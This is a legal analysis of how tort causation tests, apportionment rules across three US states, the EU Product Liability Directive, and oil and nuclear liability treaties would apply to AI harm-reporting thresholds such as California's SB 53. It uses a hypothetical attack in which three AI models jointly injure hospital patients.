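California's courts use the substantial-factor test, which includes but-for causation and extends beyond it. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy had drowned at a lake during an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the adults negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The trial judge had defined that phrase as a cause without which the injury would not have occurred. The California Supreme Court disapproved the instruction because "proximate" could mislead jurors into looking for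 the cause closest to the death in time and space. It told trial judges to ask instead whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court explained that a contribution needs only to be more than negligible or theoretical to count as "substantial". A shipyard worker had inhaled asbestos from many companies' products and died of lung cancer. The jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault, and the court upheld its liability. The court also warned against using the word "substantial" to excuse a defendant whose small contribution was a but-for cause of the injury.

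*Rutherford* has a second holding relevant to AI incidents. Because no doctor could identify the fibres that had started the cancer, the court allowed plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that exposure to a defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos, and so in the risk of cancer. A lawyer might compare this to an attack in which several models each supply part of the code and nobody can tell which part did the decisive damage. But the court was responding to scientific uncertainty specific to asbestos cancers, and extending its rule to software would be new.

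Two of California's standard jury instructions (CACI) put the general test into plain language. CACI 430 defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and excludes remote or trivial factors. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. According to the accompanying notes, judges should omit that sentence when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. Under CACI 431, a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

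SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" is close in meaning to "substantial factor", which CACI 430 explains as something that contributed to the harm. A lawyer could still argue that the legislature deliberately avoided the substantial-factor test, since it chose different words over one of the best-known phrases in California tort law. *Rutherford* would be an obvious starting point for a California court interpreting SB 53. The court would probably find that the statute requires no minimum percentage and excludes only negligible contributions.

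### When either model would have been enough

Redundant causes are the main reason that courts don't rely on the but-for test alone. In the classic case, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed by itself. Under that test alone, each person who negligently lit a fire could argue that the house would have burned anyway, and the owner would recover nothing.

Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats each of several acts as a factual cause of harm if each would have caused it at the same time without the others. The Restatement binds courts only if they adopt it, but this result is well established, and California reaches it by leaving out the last sentence of CACI 430.

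In the variant of the attack where either A or B alone would have injured all 90 people, both are factual causes of all 90 injuries under tort law. This principle is settled, but it applies only if both models actually acted on the victims. If B had already disabled a hospital's equipment and injured its patients before A got into the network, A did not cause those injuries, even if it was capable of causing them. Investigators would therefore have to establish the sequence of events as well as each model's abilities.

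The original example is harder, because neither A nor B can injure the third group of victims without C's help. The Restatement's commentary covers a similar situation, in which three people independently lean on a parked car and push it over the edge of a mountain road. One person's force would not have moved the car, but the force of any two would have been enough. The Restatement treats all three people as causes, even though no one person's force was necessary, because each contributed to a combination that would have been sufficient.

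On this reasoning, A and C form one sufficient combination for those 30 victims, and B and C form another. If models A and B both acted on those victims, A contributed to 20 + 30 = 50 injuries and B to 30 + 30 = 60. The 10 people whom C could have injured alone don't count toward either total.

A's total is exactly 50, and the state acts require more than 50, so A would miss the threshold and B would pass it. This result combines tort law on redundant causes with the victim-by-victim count, and no authority has endorsed that combination for an AI statute.

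Section 36 of the Restatement limits liability for trivial contributions. Suppose a model D also took part in the variant where A or B would have sufficed, but only reformatted a list of email addresses. D might technically belong to a sufficient combination, but its developer would not be liable. This limit applies only when the contribution was redundant. If the attack would have failed without the reformatted list, D's small contribution was necessary and the limit does not protect its developer.

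This distinction could matter under the AI laws, because "materially" might exclude every small contribution or only those that made no difference. The Restatement and *Rutherford* both point to the second reading. A developer would reply that a trivial task stays trivial even if the attacker happened to need it, and that any spreadsheet program could have done the same.

### Material contribution in the House of Lords

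The closest match to the statutory phrase comes from Britain. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from hammers, and his employer had no practical way to control the hammer dust. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction equipment the employer had neglected. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords, then the highest court for Scottish appeals, held that he needed to show only that the grinder dust had materially contributed to his disease. Lord Reid explained that any contribution is material unless it is too small for a court to take into account.

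In the invented attack, the result of this test depends on what each model actually did. If A and B both had a real part in the process that injured a patient, both contributed to the injury, whether or not the patient would have escaped injury without one of them. If that was true of every patient, A and B each contributed to all 90 injuries. This test is the most favourable to a regulator, and it fits the ordinary meaning of "contribute" well.

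The British case is a limited guide to SB 53. A California court is free to ignore it, and nothing in the committee analyses suggests that legislators had British law in mind. The case also involved a disease that builds up as dust accumulates, so every breath could plausibly make it worse. Harm from a cyberattack does not always accumulate this way. If B alone switches off a ventilator, A's failed attempt to do the same adds nothing to the patient's injury.

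British law treats contributing to the risk of harm separately from contributing to the harm itself. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after more than one employer had exposed them. Doctors could not determine which employer's asbestos was responsible, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary rules. The House of Lords made an exception and held the employers liable for materially increasing the risk. Later courts have kept the exception narrow.

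Suppose A and B separately attack the same hospital, one of them injures a patient, and nobody can tell which. Each increased the risk to the patient, but only one contributed to the injury. Under *Bonnington*, the patient would have no claim without evidence about which model caused it, while an exception like *Fairchild* might allow a claim against both developers.

The AI laws require a material contribution to the harm itself, whereas *Fairchild* accepted a material increase in the risk of harm. The laws do use the word "risk", but their definition concerns a risk that the developer's conduct "will materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or damage. Before release, the developer asks how likely such a contribution is. After an incident, a reportable harm must result from the risk having materialised, which implies that the contribution took place. A regulator could still urge developers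 to report uncertain cases, but a duty to report every model that merely raised the risk would need a broader reading of the text.

### "Contribute" in the Clean Air Act

Air pollution law is closer to the AI laws than tort law, which deals with injured people and the defendants they sue. In air pollution law, a regulator applies the word "contribute" to many sources that affect one total.

Under the Clean Air Act, a state must prohibit emissions in amounts that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet federal air-quality standards. Wind mixes pollution from several upwind states, and no single state may be responsible for the failure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled this in 2011 with a rule that had two steps:

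- It screened out any upwind state whose pollution made up less than 1 percent of the relevant standard at every affected downwind location. For fine particles, with an annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the screening level was 0.15.
- It then required the remaining states to make the reductions that were available at or below a set cost per ton. A state with many cheap options had to cut more than one that had already installed expensive equipment.

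A federal appeals court struck down the rule, partly because it thought each state's reductions had to be proportional to its share of the pollution. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to two in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the statute did not prescribe a method for dividing responsibility, and that proportional shares become unworkable when many upwind states affect many downwind ones. But the EPA could not force a state to cut more than was needed to solve the problem in every downwind state it affected, or to go below the 1 percent level. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the statute regulated amounts of pollution and did not allow the agency to consider costs.

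The EPA compares all the pollution at a location with the air-quality standard, and it tests each state's contribution against a separate, much lower level. A state that adds 2 percent can't claim to comply on the ground that its 2 percent alone would leave the air clean. The whole-harm reading of the AI laws works the same way, with a large threshold for the incident and a small one for the model's part in it.

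The EPA's use of cost might suit safeguard policy, but it is a poor guide to what "materially contribute" means, because the cost of prevention does not change what a model did. Under a cost-based policy, a regulator could concentrate on the developer that could have prevented the most harm at the lowest cost. If A's developer could have blocked the attack with a simple filter, while B's would have had to withdraw the model, A's would face the heavier demands.

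Applying the 1 percent threshold would hardly narrow the AI laws. One percent of 50 people is half a person, so a model that contributed to a single injury would meet it. The decision also gives no direct authority for such a number. It concerned a federal agency and the word "significantly". It also relied on a doctrine of judicial deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), although the Court left earlier holdings in place.

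According to Gluck, California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions, while New York gives its regulators direct rulemaking authority. New York's Department of Financial Services might therefore try to set a screening level for contributions. A developer could challenge the rule by arguing that the department can implement the definition but not rewrite it.

### The results compared

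The table shows how many injuries each model contributed to under the tests. The figures for C assume that A and B could not complete an attack without it. The last column covers the variant in which either A or B alone would have been enough to injure everyone.

| Test | A | B | C | Variant: A and B each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| But-for cause of each injury | 20 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| But-for cause, plus the rule on redundant causes | 50 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
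| Real part in the process that caused each injury | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The second row assumes that A and B both acted on the victims whom either could have injured. The third row assumes that all three models took part in every injury in the original attack, and that A and B did so in the variant. If these assumptions were wrong, the numbers would be lower.

In California, someone who sued over one of the 20 injuries that required A would have little trouble proving factual causation, but would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The rule on redundant causes is just as well settled when two causes each suffice and operate together. The Restatement supports extending that rule to combinations such as A with C, but the extension is less certain in any particular state. Every figure in the table is an inference under SB 53 and its counterparts, because no court has decided whether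 to apply a tort test to a reporting statute.

The choice of test matters less if all the harm of an incident counts once a model has contributed materially to it. On that broad count, A's part in 20 injuries, more than a fifth of the total, would very likely be material, so all 90 would count against the threshold. In the original attack, A and B would both pass the threshold under every row. The tests would give different results only in the variant, where a strict but-for approach finds that neither model contributed to an attack the two of them carried out. A court would have good reason to reject that result, as courts did with the two fires.

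If the harm is instead counted victim by victim, the outcome depends on the causation test. Neither developer's model passes the threshold under the but-for test, only B's does under the rule on redundant causes, and both do if playing a real part in each injury is enough.

Developers also have to apply a test before release, and the but-for test is awkward then because it requires forecasting what an attacker would do without A. To find out whether A could play a real part in an attack, its developer can give it the individual steps and see which ones it completes. The developer would still need to consider how other tools might use the results.

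## How liability law divides harm among several contributors

When a court finds that several defendants caused an injury, it must also decide how much each one pays. Courts have long done this in cases against shipowners, drug makers and asbestos companies, so lawyers may look to the rules from those cases when applying an AI harm threshold to several models. The same rules would determine what the developers in the hypothetical attack owe its victims, because the state AI acts leave compensation to other law.

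### Joint and several liability

Suppose models A, B and C all contributed to one patient's injury, the patient lost $1 million, and a court holds all three developers liable. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any one of them. Under several liability, each developer pays only its own share, so the patient has to collect from all three to recover the full amount.

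The choice between several liability and joint and several liability matters most when a defendant can't pay. If C's developer owes $110,000 for its 11 percent share and has no money, the patient goes without that amount under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the other two developers have to cover it.

A developer that pays more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. If A's developer has a 39 percent share and pays the whole $1 million, it can seek $500,000 from B's developer and $110,000 from C's, which would reduce its own payment to $390,000. The patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

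Courts first separate the harm by cause where they can, then apply these rules to the indivisible harm that remains. If A injured 48 patients in one group of hospitals and B injured 42 in another, a patient from the first group has a claim against A's developer alone. But if A and B together shut down a ventilator and the patient died, the death is indivisible, so these rules apply.

A percentage of fault does not make a harm such as death divisible. A jury can hold B's developer 50 percent to blame for a death, but that percentage only determines how the damages are divided, not how much of the death B caused.

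American courts once made every culpable defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, however small its share of the fault. In California, this rule survived even after courts began comparing the parties' fault, as the state's Supreme Court described in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). California and New York limited the rule in 1986. California's voters did so through Proposition 51, whose findings call for holding defendants liable "in closer proportion to their degree of fault".

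### The assumed shares of fault

For the worked example, assume that a jury assigns 39 percent of the fault to A's developer, 50 percent to B's and 11 percent to C's. These are the Shapley shares of the 90 injuries, converted to percentages and rounded.

Using Shapley shares as shares of fault is only a convenience. A Shapley share measures how many injuries a model adds, while a share of fault depends mainly on how badly its developer behaved. A jury could assign A's developer far less than 39 percent if the developer had built excellent safeguards that a skilled attacker still defeated, and could assign C's developer far more than 11 percent if that developer had ignored repeated warnings. A negligence claim fails against a developer that has a causal share but was not at fault.

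The patient's $1 million in damages consists of $200,000 for medical expenses, $300,000 for lost earnings and $500,000 for pain and distress. The patient did nothing wrong, and for now the jury compares only the three developers' fault.

### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, as published by Public.Law, each defendant owes non-economic damages, such as those for pain and distress, only in proportion to its own fault. Economic damages, which include medical bills, lost earnings and repair costs, remain joint. The patient could therefore collect $500,000 in economic damages from A's developer plus 39 percent of the $500,000 in non-economic damages, for a total of $695,000.

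New York law produces the same figures under a different rule. Article 16 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules limits a defendant's liability for non-economic loss to its own share, but only if that share is "fifty percent or less" (New York State Senate, *Limited liability of persons jointly liable*, 2014). B's developer has a share of exactly 50 percent, so the limit protects it. At 51 percent, it could have to pay the full $1 million. The limit applies to personal injury claims, so a hospital suing over ruined equipment could still collect its whole loss from any liable developer.

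Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 1602* lists several exceptions to the limit on a defendant's liability, including for developers that acted with reckless disregard for the safety of others and for defendants who knowingly acted in concert. A defendant that wants the limit must also prove its share of the total liability, under section 1603 as reproduced in Lumen Learning's *NY Personal Injury Law*. A developer that can't find out what the other models involved did might fail to prove its share.

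Under the Illinois statute *735 ILCS 5/2-1117*, every liable defendant is jointly liable for medical expenses. For all other damages, including lost earnings, a defendant with less than 25 percent of the fault pays only its share, while one with 25 percent or more can have to pay the full amount. Either A's developer or B's developer could therefore have to pay the full $1 million. C's developer would owe at most $288,000, which is the $200,000 in medical expenses plus 11 percent of the remaining $800,000.

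The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1464*, a bill in the 2025–2026 legislature, would raise the threshold from 25 to 50 percent, but the statute still used 25 percent in August 2026. The change would reduce the maximum A's developer could owe to $512,000. It wouldn't help B's developer, because the bill protects only defendants below 50 percent, while New York also protects those at exactly 50.

The gap is wider for large property losses. Suppose the attack also destroyed $1.4 billion of hospital equipment. C's developer could owe all of it in California or New York, but only 11 percent, or $154 million, in Illinois. But Illinois limits its rule to "physical damage to property", so a hospital that lost only data could argue that the older joint rule still applies.

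### When the claim is about a defective product

The three states also treat product liability claims differently. In these claims, the plaintiff alleges that a product was defective and can often win without proving that its maker was careless.

California's courts have made an exception to Proposition 51 when a single defective product causes the harm. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a bicycle case, the Court of Appeal held that everyone in the chain of distribution remains jointly liable for all the damages, including non-economic damages such as pain. But in *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1998), where several companies' asbestos products had contributed to one illness, the court allowed non-economic damages to be divided by each product's share of the harm. If a company sold an agent built on A, and the agent was defective because of A, that company and A's developer would probably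 be jointly liable under *Wimberly*. A and B, which the attacker combined, look more like the asbestos products in *Arena*.

New York's exception applies when the claimant can't bring a manufacturer into court. If the manufacturer would have been strictly liable, another defendant in the product case, such as a distributor, has to cover the manufacturer's share too. For example, if a foreign company made model C and an American company sold access to it, the American company could have to pay both companies' shares. The exception wouldn't make model A's developer pay for C, because C is a different product.

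Illinois has no similar exception in its 25 percent rule, which expressly covers strict product liability. However, the Illinois Supreme Court holds defendants fully liable when they act in concert to cause an indivisible harm, according to Casemine's *Affirmation of Joint and Several Liability in Concerted Negligence Under Section 2-1117*. This does not apply to two developers whose models a stranger combined, because they did not act in concert.

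### Adding the attacker

The comparison so far leaves out the attacker, who is most to blame. Suppose the jury assigns the attacker 60 percent of the fault and divides the other 40 percent among the developers in the same proportions as before. The developers' shares fall to 15.6, 20 and 4.4 percent. The table shows the most the patient could collect from each developer in a negligence claim, although the total recovery cannot exceed $1 million.

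| State | Attacker's share | A's developer | B's developer | C's developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California | 0% | $695,000 | $750,000 | $555,000 |
| New York | 0% | $695,000 | $750,000 | $555,000 |
| Illinois | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $288,000 |
| California | 60% | $578,000 | $600,000 | $522,000 |
| New York | 60% | $578,000 | $600,000 | $522,000 |
| Illinois | 60% | $324,800 | $360,000 | $235,200 |

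States differ on whether the attacker is assigned a share of the fault. *DaFonte* requires California juries to consider everyone at fault for the injury, including people outside the lawsuit. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California court reduced the non-economic damages a negligent bar owed because a gunman bore most of the fault for a shooting in its car park. An AI developer would likewise argue that a hacker's share of the fault should reduce the non-economic damages the developer owes.

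New York also lets a negligent defendant attribute part of the fault to a deliberate wrongdoer, but it disregards a person outside the lawsuit if the victim shows that no reasonable effort could have brought that person under the court's authority. An anonymous foreign hacker would probably be disregarded. If C's developer were unreachable too, the shares of A and B would rise to about 44 and 56 percent. B's developer would then exceed the 50 percent threshold and could owe the full $1 million.

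In Illinois, the total fault includes that of the plaintiff, the defendants the plaintiff sued, and most third parties the defendants brought into the case, so an attacker whom nobody sued does not count. A developer sued alone would have all the fault unless it brought in the others. If the attacker is brought into the case and the court compares deliberate wrongdoing with carelessness, the developers of A and B both fall below 25 percent of the fault, and the most each could owe drops by more than 60 percent.

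### California's bar on blaming the AI

When a plaintiff in California attributes harm to AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule to the Civil Code (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

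The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's false promise of a discount by arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument. TechNet, an industry group, warned that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability on developers. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defence that no Californian defendant appeared to have used. The law firm Baker Botts also concludes that the law creates no strict liability and that a plaintiff must still prove causation and foreseeability.

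When an attack involves several models, the words "person or entity" matter most. A's developer can't reduce the damages it owes by claiming that A acted on its own. It can argue that B's developer was careless, that a hospital failed to install a security update, or that the attacker bears most of the blame. Since a model is neither a person nor a legal entity, a jury can't assign 30 percent of the fault to B itself and has to divide all of it among people and organisations.

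A's developer might still argue that B caused the harm autonomously, because the ban most naturally refers to the AI that the defendant developed, modified or used. The developer could make this argument to show that A had no part in the injury. If A did have a part, the argument would not help, because California assigns shares of fault only to people and organisations.

The new section also fits closely with SB 53, whose conduct clause covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A developer can no longer use that lack of supervision as a defence in a lawsuit. But neither law makes a developer liable merely because its model acted alone.

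### Market-share liability

Sometimes a victim can prove that one of several products caused an injury but not which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the same direction and a pellet from one of their guns struck a third man in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and held both liable when neither could. If the same hospital suffered two separate attacks, one involving A and the other B, a patient who could not prove which attack injured them might rely on this case.

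The rule works poorly when there are many possible defendants. About 200 companies made DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that caused cancer in some of the patients' daughters. Decades later, few daughters could identify the company whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company that could not prove it hadn't made the pills her mother took would pay in proportion to its market share. The court later confirmed that this liability is several, so a company does not pay the shares of manufacturers missing from the suit.

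New York's highest court adopted a broader version of market-share liability in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based each company's liability on its share of the national market, and it held companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy liable even if they could prove they had not made the pills a particular mother took. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected market-share liability in *Smith v. Eli Lilly* (1990).

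Market share is a reasonable measure for DES because every company made the drug to the same formula. A company with 20 percent of the market caused roughly 20 percent of the injuries, so over many lawsuits its payments would approach the harm it had done. The models in the invented attack aren't interchangeable. One may find a software flaw that another cannot, and a popular model may have safeguards that make it almost useless to attackers, so its market share would be a poor measure of its share of the harm.

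Market-share liability might suit a narrower case, in which an attacker certainly used one of five similar chatbots for a simple task but left no record of which one. A court would still have to choose how to measure market share. Counting paying subscribers, total queries or dangerous queries would give different shares, and nobody counts the queries to a model that people run on their own computers.

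If courts ever extended market-share liability to AI, California's version would give developers a better reason to keep logs than New York's. Under *Sindell*, a developer with complete logs could avoid paying by showing that the attacker had not used its service, but the same proof would not help under *Hymowitz*.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that put the component into a finished product.

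Article 12 requires member states to ensure that companies liable for the same damage under the directive can be held jointly and severally liable, even if they worked on different products. If A and B were both defective and together injured one patient, either developer could have to pay for the patient's whole loss. National law would govern the developers' claims against each other. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, makes developers jointly liable only when their work belongs to one chain of development.

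Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, mention third parties who exploit a product's security weaknesses. An attacker's fault therefore wouldn't reduce what the patient could collect from A's developer, but in California it would reduce the non-economic damages. The developer could still seek repayment from the attacker, though it might recover little.

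The patient would first have to prove that A was defective. Criminals can use a safe product to cause harm, so a model isn't defective merely because it explains computer networks to a thief. The directive also compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of destroyed equipment, even if the loss ran to billions.

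The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets no minimum number of victims. The 1985 directive it replaces let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries across all accidents caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could not be lower than 70 million ecus, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The revised directive removes the option to set such a cap.

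### Oil spills involving two ships

The closest structural matches to the AI thresholds are treaties that set a monetary limit for each operator and also anticipate incidents with several operators. One of them, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, covers pollution from oil tankers. Its text appears in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the IOPC Funds, intergovernmental bodies that compensate spill victims when the shipowner's payment falls short.

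A shipowner is liable without proof of fault, but can normally limit its liability for one incident to an amount based on the ship's size. The limit is 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for a ship of up to 5,000 tons. Each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a total of 89.77 million SDR. An owner loses the limit if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

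When two or more ships are involved, Article IV makes their owners "jointly and severally liable for all such damage which is not reasonably separable". If two tankers collide and investigators can show that one ship's oil reached only the northern beaches and the other's only the southern ones, each owner pays for the damage from its own oil. If the oil mixed at sea, each owner is liable for all the damage, up to its own limit.

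Suppose one ship measures 5,000 tons and the other 50,000. Their owners' liability limits are 4.51 million and about 32.9 million SDR. If the inseparable damage comes to 30 million, the larger ship's owner could have to pay all of it. If it comes to 60 million, the two owners together would owe at most 37.4 million, and the 1992 Fund could pay the remaining 22.6 million for damage in a member country. The fund's ceiling is 203 million SDR per incident, including what the owners pay.

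The convention compares the full 60 million with each owner's limit, without first dividing it between the ships. In this respect it resembles the whole-harm reading of the AI laws.

### Nuclear accidents involving several operators

The nuclear treaties use almost the same formula. The 1963 Vienna Convention makes several operators jointly and severally liable to the extent that the damage attributable to each is "not reasonably separable" (Centre for International Law, *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, 2019). No operator pays more than its own limit. An explanatory text from the IAEA confirms that the money available to victims is therefore the sum of the operators' liabilities, and leaves ordinary law to determine how the operators divide the cost among themselves.

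If one operator's limit is $300 million and another's is $200 million, victims of $600 million in inseparable damage would receive at most $500 million. But if both operators' material is travelling in the same vehicle or ship, the total can't exceed the higher of the two limits, so the victims would receive at most $300 million.

Under the convention, if two installations owned by the same operator are involved in an accident, the operator is liable up to its limit for each, which doubles the money available. A country can avoid this by treating installations on the same site as one. The drafters saw that a numerical rule depends on what counts as a unit, and AI legislators face the same problem when one company runs two models. Combining nuclear installations lowers the operator's maximum liability, but adding up the harm from two models makes the company more likely to cross the threshold.

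The Paris Convention, a parallel treaty mainly among European countries, also makes several operators jointly and severally liable, but no operator has to pay more than its own limit. A 2004 protocol that took effect on 1 January 2022 raised the minimum liability amount to €700 million (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020).

### Where the liability analogy fails

These rules determine who pays after harm has occurred, whereas an AI harm threshold determines which developers have to assess, plan and report. Much of that work comes before any harm. The shares of fault that California, New York and Illinois use are not set until a verdict, which is too late for a pre-release assessment or a 72-hour report.

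Shares of fault also depend on who appears in court. In the New York example, B's share rises from 50 to 56 percent because C's developer cannot be sued there. That is tolerable when the aim is to compensate a patient from the available defendants, but it would be a strange way to decide whether B took part in a catastrophe.

The main justification for joint liability, that it protects victims when a defendant has vanished or gone bankrupt, is also weaker for reporting. A report costs relatively little, and one developer's report does not discharge another's debt, so there is nothing to recover in a contribution claim. Still, dividing the harm could leave no developer with a duty to report it, so an official who needs information faces a risk like the patient's.

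A shipowner whose spill exceeds its liability limit owes nothing beyond that limit, whereas a developer whose incident exceeds an AI threshold takes on duties. The treaties' drafters could hold each owner liable for all the inseparable damage because the limit kept that liability insurable. The state AI acts cap the penalties for violations, but they put no similar ceiling on the harm that counts.

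The treaties also identify a responsible party in advance. Every tanker has an owner, and governments designate the operator of each nuclear installation. The Vienna Convention concentrates liability on that operator and bars most claims against its suppliers. According to the IAEA's explanatory text, it does this so that victims need not prove who else was at fault and suppliers need not buy duplicate insurance. Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar, proposed a similar approach to AI in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, with strict liability for high-risk systems centred on a single responsible operator. The proposal would simplify a patient's claim against a company that sells an agent built from several models, but it is harder to apply when the only person who combined the models is an anonymous attacker.

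The oil convention exempts an owner if a third party's intentional act "wholly caused" the damage, while the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability exempts damage from war and insurrection but has no general exemption for sabotage. Spills and reactor accidents are usually unintended. For AI misuse, an exemption for intentional acts could free developers from liability in most of the cases that worry legislators, unless courts read "wholly" strictly enough to deny the exemption whenever the developer had contributed to the harm.

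### What legislators could borrow

Liability law's order of steps carries over to AI incidents. A court starts with the patient's full $1 million loss, determines who contributed, and only then limits what each defendant pays. New York's 50 percent cutoff and Illinois's 25 percent cutoff protect minor contributors without reducing the loss the court counts. An AI law could do the same by measuring the whole incident against the threshold and giving minor contributors lighter duties, such as a brief notice instead of a full investigation.

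A lawyer for A's developer could object that courts divide liability at the stage where the defendant faces consequences, and that under the AI laws those consequences begin at the threshold. The objection has some force for a duty that could vary in size, such as paying a penalty. It has less force for reporting or for the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, because a model can't be suspended in proportion to a 39 percent share.

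The test of reasonable separability also works well for the threshold. It gives the same result as the victim-by-victim count and does not require calculating shares, although investigators must still find out which models affected which victims.

Legislators could also adopt the treaties' definition of an incident. The oil and nuclear conventions all count a "series of occurrences having the same origin" as one incident. Under that wording, one attacker's month-long campaign against 30 hospitals would probably be a single incident, while unrelated attacks with the same model probably would not. SB 53 leaves open whether a series of attacks counts as one incident. The oil convention's definition also includes an event that creates a grave and imminent threat of pollution, so its rules on the cost of preventive measures can apply before any oil reaches a beach.

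Both nuclear treaties also contain a rule that bears on model C, which is too small to be a frontier model. When a nuclear incident and another incident jointly cause damage, Article 3 of the Paris Convention treats any damage that cannot be separated between the two as nuclear damage (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, 2022). If a reactor accident and a chemical fire together made a building unusable, the reactor's operator would be liable for the building under the convention. An AI law with the same rule would count an injury that A and C caused together as harm from a frontier model, and A's developer could not exclude it by pointing to C's contribution.

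## Open-weight and closed models in the same incident

The state AI acts have no counterpart to the Paris Convention's rule on mixed incidents. A developer's duties under them depend on how much computing power went into its model, who used that power and the developer's revenue, not on whether it publishes the model's weights. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier draft with a $100 million revenue threshold, explains that a large developer must publish a safety policy, document each frontier model it deploys and report incidents, whether its models are open-weight or closed.

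In the hypothetical attack, the acts cover the developers of A and B but not the developer of C, even if the attack would have failed without C.

### Compute, revenue and location

Unless C's developer has also trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, it has no duties under the California, New York or Illinois act. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models, but only from frontier developers, and New York's act doesn't mention such reports. C's developer could still report the attack through the channel that each state must open to the public.

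Most models are in C's position, below 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that level, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The revenue threshold matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that publishes the weights of a frontier model has only the lighter duties that apply to smaller frontier developers. These don't include assessing catastrophic risk, so nobody may have examined how its model could work with A or B. New York's penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers, which weakens the start-up's incentive to comply. *More on SB 53*, a Substack post written before the California bill passed, objects that a model of this size "doesn't become safer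 because a lean startup trained it".

New York's act can also apply to foreign companies. If someone in Buffalo runs a downloaded copy of a foreign company's frontier model, the model is operating partly in New York, which is enough for the act to apply even if the company has never done business there. Collecting a penalty from it could be much harder than establishing that the act applies.

### Harm from a model outside the laws

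The people C injured still count toward the total, even though C itself is excluded. The definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths and injuries "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", and this incident involved two, A and B. The definition doesn't require a frontier model to have caused each injury. Under the broad whole-harm reading, A's developer and B's developer therefore each count all 90 injuries, including the 10 that C could have caused alone.

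The injuries C causes could even determine whether the other developers have to report. In a smaller attack with separate targets, A might injure 25 people, B 20 and C 10. The total of 55 passes the threshold only because it includes C's 10. The developers of A and B would then have to report, but C's developer would not. If each developer counts only the people its own model injured, neither A nor B passes the threshold.

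The developers of A and B could fairly complain that a model the law didn't cover had pushed them over the threshold, especially if they faced suspension under the FRONTIER Act while every downloaded copy of C kept running. But if they didn't report, the state might not hear about the attack from any developer.

If attackers used only C, the incident would involve no frontier model and so would fall outside the definition, however many people it killed. California's legislators knew about this gap, since SB 53's findings (in AGORA's copy of the act) state that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

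### Who is the developer after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. It complicates coverage because one company may supply most of the computing power and another may make the change that matters in an attack.

California and New York count later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, and JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, describes the total as cumulative. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A model's total can therefore pass the threshold even if no single company's share does.

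The table applies this reading to four cases, with operations in scientific notation.

| Case | Frontier model? | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| C's developer trains C with 4 × 10^25 | No | Nobody |
| Another company fine-tunes C with 7 × 10^25 more | Yes, 1.1 × 10^26 in total | Probably nobody |
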